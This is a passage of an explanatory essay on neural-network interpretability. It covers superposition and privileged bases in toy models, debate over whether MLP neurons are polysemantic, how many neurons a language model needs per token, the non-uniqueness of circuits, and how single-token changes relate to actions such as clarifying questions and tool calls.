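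In a larger experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues calculated the fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself. For a vector in the 120-degree arrangement, this is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds, so three features take up two dimensions. The trained networks' values clustered at such fractions, including a half for opposite pairs and two fifths for pentagons. The researchers suspect that this geometry is at least partly specific to their toy models.

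They also found that as a feature became rarer or more important, the best solution switched abruptly between ignoring it, overlapping it with others and giving it its own dimension. So even in the work that made the case for superposition, networks shared dimensions only under some conditions. Whether a real language model meets those conditions has to be tested.

### Why neurons have a special status

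In these first experiments, no activation function acts on h, so rotating h by any angle and adjusting W to match does not change the reconstruction. Turning the 120-degree arrangement by 90 degrees would make the second coordinate respond to all three features instead of two, so it means little to ask what that coordinate stands for. It means equally little to ask this about a coordinate of the residual stream, which can be rotated in the same way.

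With an activation function, rotating a layer's neurons can change its output. For example, ReLU turns activations of 1 and −1 into 1 and 0. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives about 1.41 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes certain directions special. This encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

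With ReLU applied to h as well, many features did line up with individual neurons. With ten features and five neurons, some neurons represented a single feature. As features became rarer, more neurons represented several, and a single network could contain both kinds of neuron. The experiment's weakness is that the network only had to copy its input, so the extra ReLU didn't help and the network tended to bypass it.

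The next task therefore required one, because the network had to output the absolute value of each input, which could now be negative. ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes this exactly with two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons could handle 20 features without sharing. When trained on 100 sufficiently rare features, networks with 40 neurons computed approximate absolute values for more than 40 of them.

They did so partly by using some neurons to correct errors caused by others. Suppose a neuron has input weights of 2 and −0.5 for two features, and output weights of 0.5 and 2. If only the second feature is active, with a value of −1, the neuron's activation is 0.5. It adds the correct 1 to the second output and an unwanted 0.25 to the first. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the activation is 2, and the neuron adds the correct 1 to the first output but an unwanted 4 to the second.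 Elhage and colleagues found pairs of neurons in which one had lopsided weights like these and the other strongly suppressed the larger error. These corrections can take up some of the neurons saved by sharing.

Many neurons in this experiment had one main feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with smaller weights. Nearly all of their strongest activations came from the main feature, while their weaker activations came from a mix of features. Researchers had already seen the same pattern in real language models, and Elhage and colleagues call the resemblance suggestive.

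### Mixed neurons without superposition

A neuron can respond to several features for reasons other than superposition, such as a rotated basis. Suppose French text raises the activations of two neurons by 1 each, while legal text raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. Both neurons respond to both features, but half the sum of their activations gives the strength of "French" and half the difference gives the strength of "legal", even when both features are present. Because there are only two features in two dimensions, they need not interfere, and a rotation would give each its own axis. No rotation could do this for three features in two dimensions.

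A network could also combine several neurons to represent one meaning. For example, it could represent "kitten" by activating one neuron for cats and another for young animals. The second neuron would also activate for puppies and calves, so kittens would be represented by two neurons that both have other uses. Ten neurons for species and ten for stages of life could cover 100 combinations. This code can be ambiguous, since an adult cat next to a puppy also activates the neurons for "cat" and "young", but each neuron has one consistent meaning.

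Superposition can also occur without mixed neurons. Qwen3-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and receives the outputs of 442,368 neurons. Even if each neuron stood for a single, different feature, their output vectors would have to overlap in the stream. The argument from too few dimensions is therefore much stronger for the stream than for the neurons, and evidence of superposition in one is not evidence of it in the other.

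### Cammarata's objection

The first circuit that researchers presented as superposition came from Inception v1. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found that a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that they had seen ordinary generalisation and composition. The two never showed another such circuit, and Cammarata knows of no other published example. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cat faces and car fronts also has a simpler explanation, which is that it responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common.

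These corrections remove the historical examples but don't refute the hypothesis. Cammarata's retraining experiments challenge it more seriously. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. In a network of the same size, trained on the same images but with architectural changes meant to help deep layers learn, 99–100% were. A shortage of neurons therefore can't by itself explain why the original layer was so hard to interpret. Cammarata blames architectural problems, which weak interpretability tools made look worse.

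The implications for language models are less clear. Inception v1 sorts images into about 1,000 categories, and its last block of layers has 1,024 output channels, so it may never have needed many more features than it had neurons. A language model that has to keep track of obscure people may need many more. Cammarata reports that most neurons in large language models are also clean, but the evidence is a preliminary audit rather than a comparison that holds model size and data fixed.

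Cammarata also trained the improved image network at sizes that differed by a factor of up to 300. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one had several specific neurons. The original argument compares overlapping features only with leaving some out, but a network that is short of neurons can also merge related features and lose the distinction between them.

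The toy models can also merge features. Elhage and colleagues found that when two features always occurred together and there was room for only one, the network represented their sum and ignored their difference. As the features became rarer, it stopped merging them and used superposition instead. Both sides can therefore accept that networks merge features, but they disagree about what happens to very rare features, the kind language models have most of.

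Cammarata explains the remaining mixtures by suggesting that neurons grow by related offshoots, like the one that went from "iy" to "do it yourself". Cammarata retrained the original Inception v1, followed the least legible neurons through training, and found them spreading into what the essay calls "reasonable, adjacent territory". Following neurons through training gives better evidence than inspecting only the finished network, because it shows each use arising from an earlier one. But someone has to judge what counts as adjacent, and it is easy to find a link between two uses after seeing both. Cammarata presents the whole account as a working hypothesis.

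### Replies and other evidence

Some critics thought the essay promised too much. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. He could be right even if every neuron had one clear meaning, since someone could know what each neuron does without knowing how hundreds of thousands of them work together. Neither criticism, as reported, addresses the reinterpreted circuits.

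inneratom-ai replied with measurements of 23 open models, asking how many neurons a model has to keep on each token for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%. If each rare feature had a neuron of its own, one might expect the share to be much lower. But superposition isn't the only possible reason for a high share, because many features may be active at once, and some neurons may do jobs that nearly every token needs.

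The best evidence for superposition in a trained language model concerns the residual stream. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Nobody disputes that tokens are real units, and here they outnumber the dimensions by 16 to 1.

The researchers calculated how strongly each token directly promotes every other token as the next one. For the token "IN", which precedes the final "E" in "ACETYLCHOLINE", the strongest connection was to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so any effect this connection has on the output makes the prediction worse. The connection exists only because the model can't set millions of connections independently when they all pass through 256 dimensions. It does little harm because other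 parts of the model outweigh it, and its effect on the output is about a thousand times smaller than the effects of the most effective connections from "IN".

This is the trade-off in the original argument, in which representing more features causes slight interference. Such connections are also common. When Turner and colleagues removed the 70% of connections with the least effect, the typical probability of the correct token fell by only about 1%. But the experiment doesn't show that MLP neurons are shared, because the researchers assumed that neurons tend to be polysemantic and replaced the MLP block with a separately trained set of features before their analysis.

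Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two sides and expects superposition, or something like it, in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. One reason is that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Another is that superposition in both places would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors is probably not worth the overhead. The lopsided neurons in the absolute-value experiment illustrate that overhead. Linsefors also cites a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components and found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than neurons. This is evidence against there being many more features than neurons only if the method finds all the features.

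This middle position fits the evidence best so far. Turner and colleagues' result supports superposition in the stream, and Cammarata's results are about neurons. The middle position would also explain why the original argument seemed convincing, since a real shortage of dimensions in the stream is easy to mistake for a shortage of neurons.

### Evidence that would tell the accounts apart

One could test for superposition by looking at which features share a neuron. If a neuron's new uses develop from its old ones, each new use should resemble an earlier one, and copies of the model saved during training should show the uses appearing in sequence. Superposition allows unrelated features to share a neuron if they rarely occur together, and the toy models tended to pair features that never did. So a neuron that acquired two strong, unrelated uses independently would be evidence for superposition.

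Finding that a neuron's uses are related would be weaker evidence against superposition. Elhage and colleagues found that when features often occur together and there is no room to make them perpendicular, the network places them close to each other. Someone labelling the result might well describe it as one main use with offshoots. Finding the same pairs in several separately trained models wouldn't settle much either, because in the toy models the pairing depends heavily on which features occur together in the data.

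A more direct test is whether later neurons read the combination. If a feature is stored across shared neurons, some later component should have input weights that recover it and cancel out the other features. Cammarata says this is missing from the car circuit. Superposition also predicts that when two features that share neurons are both present, the model will read both less accurately, like the half-strength readings in the 120-degree example. A researcher could test this by writing texts that contain both features, which almost never occur together in ordinary text. A composed code instead predicts that each neuron involved has a meaning relevant to the whole. Shone and Dunlap found something like this for facts, where the contributing neurons generally represent related concepts.

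Researchers could also vary the number of neurons. Elhage and colleagues expected less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which have more neurons for the same amount of computation. In Cammarata's audits, models with and without experts looked roughly similar. This is slight evidence against a shortage of neurons as the main cause, but if few neurons are mixed in either kind of model, there is little difference to find. It would be more informative to train language models on the same data, with the same residual stream width, and vary only the number of neurons per layer. The narrower MLP blocks should have more neurons with unrelated uses if a shortage of neurons causes superposition, or broader neurons, like those in the image networks, if Cammarata is right.

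## Why one prediction depends on many neurons

It is hard to tell which neurons were responsible for a given prediction, even if nearly every neuron has one main job, as Cammarata thinks. Many different combinations of activations lead to the same output, and a model needs tens of thousands of neurons or more to roughly preserve its predictions for a single token.

### Different activations, same output

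Suppose an MLP block has three neurons and the residual stream has two dimensions. The output vectors are (1, 0) for neuron P, (0, 1) for neuron Q and (1, 1) for neuron R. If P and Q both have an activation of 1 and R has 0, the block adds (1, 1) to the stream. If R has an activation of 1 and the others have 0, the block adds (1, 1) again. Later layers receive only the sum, so their outputs cannot depend on which neurons produced it.

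When an MLP block has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, some combination of changes to the neurons' activations always leaves the block's output unchanged. In Qwen3-8B, each MLP block multiplies 12,288 activations by a matrix with 4,096 rows, one for each dimension of the stream. By the rank-nullity theorem, the activations can change in at least 12,288 − 4,096 = 8,192 independent directions without affecting the output.

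*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls such directions disconnected and shows how they can mislead researchers who use activation patching. Suppose two neurons have exactly opposite output vectors. Both activate at 3 on one prompt and 1 on another, so their contributions cancel each time. A researcher who copies only the first neuron's activation from the first prompt into the second gets activations of 3 and 1, which no longer cancel. The output changes, so the neuron seems to explain the difference between the prompts, although the pair contributed nothing to either.

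Patching the whole block guards against this mistake, because the two neurons would then still cancel each other out. The " an" neuron in GPT-2 passes this check, since patching it alone had almost the same effect as patching its whole block.

The figure of 8,192 applies to changes a researcher could make to the activations by hand. In normal use, the block computes all its activations from one vector of 4,096 numbers, so the combinations that arise form a surface of at most 4,096 dimensions within the 12,288-dimensional space. The activations from two real prompts may never differ in a way that the output matrix cancels exactly.

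*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last position, and presents an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from a model's internal activations. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof to the probabilities for the next token. The proofs assume exact real numbers, whereas computers round. But someone with the model and its exact output probabilities could in principle work out the prompt, rerun the model and read every activation.

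The token a model produces is not enough to identify which neurons produced it, because it contains far less information than the activations of those neurons. Normalisation removes the length of the final vector, adding a constant to all the logits does not change the softmax output, and taking the top token discards everything except which logit is largest. Many prompts have "the" as their most probable next token, with different neurons active in each.

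### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even if we knew every activation, we would not know which ones mattered to the prediction. Researchers usually try to find out by looking for a circuit, a small part of the model that can produce the behaviour without the rest. If there were only one such part, finding it would identify the responsible neurons.

More than one circuit can often account for the same behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate, and found many circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit also had several valid interpretations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the same problem in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Depending on the input, the search can return circuits that differ in structure but are interchangeable.

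A counting argument shows that many different sets of neurons can have nearly the same total effect on a prediction. Thirty neurons can form more than a billion different subsets. If each neuron adds between 0 and 1 to one token's lead over another, every subset adds between 0 and 30. Dividing that range into steps of 0.001 gives 30,000 steps, so at least one step must contain more than 35,000 subsets, with totals within 0.001 of each other. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses similar matches between sets of connections to prove that circuits with little overlap can produce the same behaviour. The totals need not match exactly, because a small difference does not change the top token if its lead is large enough.

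*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests whether separate parts of a neuron circuit in real language models are each enough to produce the model's answer. Such alternatives were common when the model was unsure and less common when it was confident. One possible reason is that a small change can decide between close candidates, so more sets of neurons are strong enough to do it. The argument about leads suggests the opposite, because a confident answer tolerates larger errors. The proof may therefore not be a good guide to how often alternatives occur in practice.

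The same paper found that two standard tests disagreed completely about the same neurons. One test set their activations to zero, and the other replaced them with activations from other text. A claim that a prediction "needs" a neuron is therefore incomplete unless it includes what replaced the neuron's activation.

### How many neurons a model needs for each token

Researchers can also ask how many neurons a model needs to keep all its predictions nearly unchanged, instead of looking for the neurons behind one behaviour. In Goodfire's test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations (7.8%) in each layer's chosen experts for each token, and loss rose by 2.9%.

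Loss is the average of −ln(probability of the correct token). If the loss starts at 2, the typical probability of the correct token is 13.5%, and a 2.9% rise in loss lowers this to 12.8%. The model still works, but its output changes slightly.

inneratom-ai objects to how Goodfire counted. Besides the experts that the router chooses, each layer of this model has a shared expert that runs on every token, and Goodfire left it untouched. If one counts its neurons too, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. (This implies that the shared expert has roughly 500 neurons per layer, since 820 out of 4,600 is about 18%.) When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, including those in the shared expert, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit.

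The 7.8% is therefore correct as a share of the chosen experts' neurons but too low as a share of all the neurons at work. By either measure, the model needs only a minority of its neurons for any one token.

In inneratom-ai's test of 23 open models, 17 of them without experts, the largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest to stay within the 2.9% limit, as mentioned earlier. But it has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about 20 times as high. The number also rose with size in the other three families of models without experts:

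| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase | Increase per doubling of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 1.6× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 1.5× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 1.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 1.2× |

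The families cover very different ranges of size, which accounts for much of the gap between 20.5 and 1.4. The gap is smaller in the last column, which is calculated from the models' nominal sizes.

A better selection method could probably manage with fewer neurons than this. The current one keeps the neurons with the strongest activations, but a strongly active neuron with a short output vector may contribute little. The test also comes from an unusual source, the account inneratom-ai's first post on the forum LessWrong, which names no individual authors. The models are public, though, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the test.

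An earlier study, *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025), supports the finding about shares. The researchers tested Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen2.5 models on nine sets of questions and other tasks. In each layer, they kept just enough of the largest activations to make up a chosen fraction of the total, and set the rest to zero. They looked for the largest share of activations they could remove while keeping at least 99% of the model's original accuracy.

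Larger models generally tolerated the removal of a larger share, although the trend was less regular outside the Gemma family. The share also varied widely between tasks and was generally higher on tasks where the model was more accurate. This test is more lenient than a limit on loss, because a model can keep its accuracy while its probabilities change a lot.

### A hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

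*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these large numbers. It reports that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject.

The model should prefer "have" after "The secretaries near the cars" and "has" after "The secretary near the cars". The researchers scored each neuron by multiplying the difference between its activations on the two phrases by an estimate of how strongly its activation affects the logit difference between the two verbs. The neurons with the highest scores formed the circuit.

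To test the circuit, they set every MLP neuron outside it to its average over a dataset. With D as the average logit difference between the correct and the incorrect verb, the circuit's faithfulness is:

faithfulness = (D with only the circuit intact − D with no neurons intact) ÷ (D with all neurons intact − D with no neurons intact)

An intact neuron keeps its own activation instead of the average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit preserves the whole difference. The researchers also ran the reverse test, replacing the activations of the circuit's neurons with their averages and leaving all the other neurons intact. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the difference should then disappear.

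A circuit of about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both tests, averaged over four types of sentence. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features needed about the same number of units. The researchers counted a neuron separately at each token position, so the circuit may contain fewer than 200 different neurons.

In a larger circuit of 500 neurons for the sentences about secretaries, most of the important neurons at "secretaries" and "near" are in the middle layers and reflect whether the noun is singular or plural. One of them, in layer 17, is active on plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", the last word before the verb, the important neurons are mostly in the final layers and reflect which form of the verb should follow.

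### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the same model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The question doesn't include the word "Texas", so the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin.

They started from the sum of the five highest logits and kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of that sum. This left 257 neurons. From these, they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

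| Group | Neurons | Layers | Examples of what the neurons respond to or promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Houston, various places in Texas |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | The word "state", statehood |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | The word "capital", Washington, D.C. |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | The names of capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | "Austin", words ending in "un" |

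The layers suggest a sequence. Neurons in the early layers respond to the city and to the words "capital" and "state". Neurons for Texas appear from layer 6 on. Between layers 17 and 23, other neurons make the name of a capital a more likely answer, and neurons in the last two layers promote "Austin" in particular. The groups overlap across layers, however, so the model does not finish one step before starting the next.

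The researchers chose these neurons for their descriptions, so we would expect the descriptions to form a coherent story. Steering is a better test, and the researchers did this by multiplying the activations of one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top prediction for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, for example, the model named the capital of a different state.

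They then took one neuron from the "say a capital" group, number 8079 in layer 23, and varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value on 50 similar questions. In most cases, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". Changing a single neuron can therefore change the top answer, even though hundreds contributed to the prediction.

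The model's answer depends on more than the 257 neurons. The researchers had removed 12 others by hand because they were active on every dataset and at many token positions. Such neurons reveal little about Dallas, but the model may still depend on them. The other 234 neurons in the circuit are also outside the six groups.

### Preserving one difference and preserving every probability

The model can need about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement but more than 100,000 for a single token because the two figures are based on different measures. Arora and colleagues measured the difference between two logits. The larger figure is based on loss, which depends on the correct token's probability and therefore on the logits of all competing tokens.

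Suppose the vocabulary contains only "have", "has" and "the". The table compares a whole model with a circuit that preserves the difference between the two verbs perfectly.

| | have | has | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model: logits | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Whole model: probabilities | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Circuit only: logits | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Circuit only: probabilities | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.867 |

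"Have" is 2 points ahead of "has" in both cases, so the circuit can score a perfect 1 for faithfulness. But the circuit's top token is now "the", and the loss has risen from 0.17 to 2.14 if "have" is correct. A neuron that raises both verbs equally can be essential to keeping the loss low, even though it has no effect on the faithfulness score.

Replacing activations with their averages also keeps the agreement circuit small. All the test sentences stop just before a verb, so neurons that signal an upcoming verb have similar activations in all of them. Setting such a neuron to its average over these sentences changes little, and the circuit only has to account for differences between sentences. In the tests of loss, the researchers set the discarded activations to zero, which also removes the effects that are common to all sentences. Arora and colleagues repeated part of their work with zeros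 and reached the same overall conclusions about which units give the smallest circuits, so the choice of replacement value does not fully explain the results.

The tests also differ in the range of text they cover. Agreement is one narrow task, and the same set of neurons can handle every sentence in it. The tests of loss use ordinary text, where a single prediction may depend on grammar, topic, style and a fact from several paragraphs earlier.

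A few neurons may be enough to determine which of two particular tokens a model predicts, which is encouraging for someone who wants to change its behaviour. But they can have this effect only because many other neurons have already made both tokens plausible.

### Facts spread over many neurons

Neuron 8079 changed the kind of answer the model gave. But Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, because the model recalls a fact through several paths at once.

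Removing one neuron rarely changes the model's answer. Suppose the correct answer leads its closest rival by 5 points, and 40 neurons each contribute 0.2 points to that lead. Removing one of them reduces the lead to 4.8, so the answer stays the same. Reaching a tie would take 25 removals, or more if later layers compensate through self-repair.

Earlier work also found that facts were spread over many neurons, and some researchers took this as a reason to give up on interpreting neurons individually. Shone and Dunlap disagree because the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. In the Dallas example, the neurons for Texas and for capitals have recognisable roles, though none contains the whole fact that Austin is the capital of Texas.

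So a fact can be readable even when it isn't stored in one place. This helps researchers understand how a model reached an answer, but the fact is still hard to remove. A neuron that represents Texas presumably also helps with other questions about Texas, so switching off enough neurons to erase one fact is likely to damage others.

### Neurons for rare tokens

Models seldom need to predict rare tokens, so these predictions may be more likely to depend on a few specialised neurons. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, tested this on the last MLP block of several GPT-2 (2019) and Pythia (2023) models. They replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its average and measured the change in loss on the rare tokens in a sample of about 25,000 tokens of web text. They defined rare tokens as the lowest 15% by frequency, after excluding extremely rare ones because their results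 were erratic.

About 1% of the neurons (roughly 50 of the 5,120 in each MLP block of GPT-2 Large) had much more influence than the rest. Below them, influence declined steadily from one neuron to the next, and most neurons had hardly any. For common tokens, there was no such group at the top.

The activations of these neurons also tended to vary together. If a group's activations were unrelated, describing how they vary would take nearly as many dimensions as there are neurons. For the rare-token neurons in the largest Pythia model tested, Liu and colleagues needed 72% as many dimensions as neurons to capture 95% of the variation, compared with 89% for randomly chosen neurons. The gap was smaller in GPT-2 Large, with 77% for rare-token neurons and 82% for randomly chosen ones.

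Liu and colleagues conclude that rare-token neurons are coordinated but do not form separate modules. The evidence for coordination is stronger than the evidence against modules. Rare-token neurons scored higher than random ones on a measure of clustering in all five models, for example 0.39 against 0.17 in one Pythia model. The difference was statistically significant in only one of the five, so it is still unclear whether the neurons form modules.

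It is also unclear how specialised the neurons are. The researchers measured the absolute size of each change in loss, as Stolfo and colleagues did, so a neuron that adjusts the model's confidence could rank highly without promoting any particular rare token. Because they averaged over many rare tokens, they could also have missed a neuron that mattered greatly for only one.

Liu and colleagues recommend editing coordinated groups of neurons instead of single neurons, but they did not test whether this works better.

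## Why an action is not a token

A neuron, or a small group of neurons, can change which token a model is most likely to produce next. That is not enough to make the model stop asking questions or call a tool more often, because neither action is a single token. How much a change in one token's logit affects an action depends on how many other ways the model can perform that action.

### The probability of an action

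An action is something an observer would name as one act, such as asking a question. Many different replies can count as the same action, so its probability is a sum:

probability of a reply = product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it

probability of an action = sum of the probabilities of all complete replies that count as that action

Identifying an action requires a way to tell which replies count as that action. For a tool call, the software that reads the model's output checks this, and it usually requires an exact format. For a clarifying question, a person or another model has to judge, and some cases will be borderline.

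A sequence of tokens can have a low probability even when each token is very likely, because the probabilities multiply. Suppose a tool call is 40 tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.99. The model then produces this exact call only 67% of the time (0.99^40). At 0.999 per token, it would do so 96% of the time. If the software also accepts the arguments in a different order, the probability of the action is higher than that of the exact sequence, because it is the sum of the probabilities of all the accepted sequences.

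These formulas use the token probabilities after the sampling settings have been applied. With a top-p cutoff of 0.95, the software discards every alternative to a token with a probability of 0.99, so the model completes the call every time. It would still do so if a neuron lowered the probability of each of the 40 tokens to 0.96.

In practice, nobody can add up the probabilities of all the replies. A reply with 20 positions and two plausible tokens at each has more than a million versions. Researchers therefore usually run the model many times and count how often the action occurs. With 100 runs, an estimate of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. For refusals, *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes a method that needs only one pass through the network. It adds up the probabilities of typical openings, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", at the first position. However, someone has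 to list the openings by hand, and the total misses any refusal that starts differently.

### Suppressing one way of asking

Suppose an assistant begins its reply with "Could you", "Which" or "Here", and the first two always lead to a clarifying question. For simplicity, "Could you" counts as one token. A neuron then lowers its logit by 2:

| | Could you | Which | Here | Asks a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
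| Without the neuron | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 80% |
| First logit lowered by 2 | 0.119 | 0.528 | 0.352 | 65% |
| First two logits lowered by 2 | 0.220 | 0.132 | 0.649 | 35% |

"Could you" loses three quarters of its probability, but the assistant still asks a question 65% of the time because "Which" gains most of that probability. Removing "Could you" completely would only lower that rate to 60%. Measuring only "Could you" would wrongly suggest that the neuron had stopped most of the questions.

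As the third row shows, a better control would need token scores that cover every common way of starting a question. Real models can start a question in many more than two ways.

One token can also belong to several actions. "I" begins both "I cannot help with that" and "I recommend the second option". Suppressing it would interfere with both the refusal and the recommendation, and the model could still refuse by starting with "Unfortunately". "Which" isn't a reliable sign of a question, since "Which one you need depends on your budget" is an answer.

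### Choices at one position and at several

One can recalculate the probability of an action after each token. Before a token is drawn, it equals the average of the probabilities that would follow each possible token, weighted by how likely those tokens are. In the example:

0.80 = 0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.20 × 0

After the first token, the probability of a question is either 1 or 0, so the model's whole choice happens at that position.

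Other choices are not made at a single position. Suppose an assistant writes up to ten sentences, and after each one has a 10% chance of adding a question and stopping. It asks a question 65% of the time. Blocking the question after one particular sentence lowers this only to 61%, so no single token determines whether the assistant asks. But a neuron that is active after every sentence can still have a large effect. If the question always began with the same token and the neuron lowered that token's logit by 2 each time, the chance after each sentence would fall to 1.5%, and the total to 14%.

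### How one token redirects the rest

If the assistant samples "Which", that word becomes part of the input for every later token. It would keep making the reply more likely to be a question even if the neuron that helped produce it were no longer active.

This feedback is stronger in an agent, a system in which software carries out what the model writes and adds the result to the model's input. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes how a different token can change the action that the software reads from the output, and how a different action can produce a different observation, such as the result of another database query. The model then continues from that observation.

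Repeated runs of the same agent part ways early. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), the median run of one coding agent diverged at token 5, about 0.5% of the way through. With Qwen3-32B, the median was token 9 at a temperature of 0.6, and token 32 at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the top token. (Small rounding differences between runs are the likely reason that they diverge at all in that case.)

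A different token doesn't always mean a different action. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) made agents branch at selected tokens and counted how many more tokens they generated before an action changed. The action changed after about 12 to 18 more tokens on ALFWorld (a simulation of household chores), 1.5 to 2 on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 30 on a search task. The method picked high-scoring tokens to branch at, so an ordinary token would probably have less influence.

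### Where outputs branch

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for individual tokens that change the outcome of a whole reply. At each position in a GPT-3.5 reply, they tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, generated 30 continuations from each and recorded the final answers. Averaging these as in the equation above gave the probability of each answer at each position. They then used a statistical model to look for sudden jumps in these probabilities. The method used about a million tokens per reply, so they studied only around 30 questions for most tasks.

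At least one jump occurred in 63% of puzzles about joining the last letters of four names, in 43% of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and in none of the coin-flip puzzles. In one question about a film actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until token 34. At that token the model named Mia Sara instead, and from then on it was nearly certain to give the wrong answer.

Some of these forking tokens look trivial. In one maths problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the next token was "(" or "by". A neuron with "(" at the top of its list of token scores could therefore change the answer, although nothing in the list is related to the answer.

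Thirty continuations give a noisy estimate, so some apparent jumps could be due to chance. The follow-up *Forking Fast* (2026) reports that with much more sampling, the probabilities become smoother at almost all positions, but the sharp changes at key forking points remain.

Replies without a jump can be unstable too. For each reply, Bigelow and colleagues estimated the chance of finishing without drawing an alternative token that would lead to very different answers. (With two possible answers, their threshold for "very different" is a shift of about 42 percentage points.) For the coin-flip puzzles, this chance averaged only 20%. Each such alternative was unlikely, but there were many opportunities to draw one.

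Measuring the entropy of each next-token distribution is another way to look for branches, and it takes less compute. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, did this for more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated while reasoning about competition maths. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, which means that one option had nearly all the probability. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, which is close to the 0.693 of an even choice between two tokens. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however" and "suppose", while those with the lowest were often word endings or pieces of code.

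Wang and colleagues then varied the temperature separately for the two groups. Lowering it for the high-entropy tokens hurt the model's scores more than lowering it for the rest. Raising it for the rest could turn the output into nonsense. This fits the idea that the reasoning can take different directions at the high-entropy tokens.

But entropy also counts uncertainty about wording. In the clarifying-question example, the first token has an entropy of 1.03, of which 0.50 comes from whether to ask a question and 0.53 from how to phrase it. In real reasoning texts, the share that comes from choosing an action seems to be even smaller. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens had a planning function, and that many of the others only varied the phrasing or the details of a calculation.

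*Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) found that the tokens with the highest entropy tend to cluster in one short stretch of text. Entropy measured over whole sentences picked out better places to branch than token entropy did, even after a correction forced the chosen tokens apart. This suggests that many real choices take up several tokens.

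Measuring how a token changes the chance of success is more direct. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) does this for "pivotal tokens", and *Cliff Tokens* (2026) does it for tokens at which the chance of a correct answer drops sharply. A pivotal token can be a reasonable choice that leads to a less promising method, and often isn't a mistake in itself.

Branching makes a neuron's influence on an action very uneven. If a neuron lowers the leading token's logit by 2, that token's probability drops from 50% to 12%, but only from 99.9% to 99.3% if the model was already nearly certain. The same activation can therefore decide the outcome where the action branches and have almost no effect a few words later.

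### Planning ahead of the token

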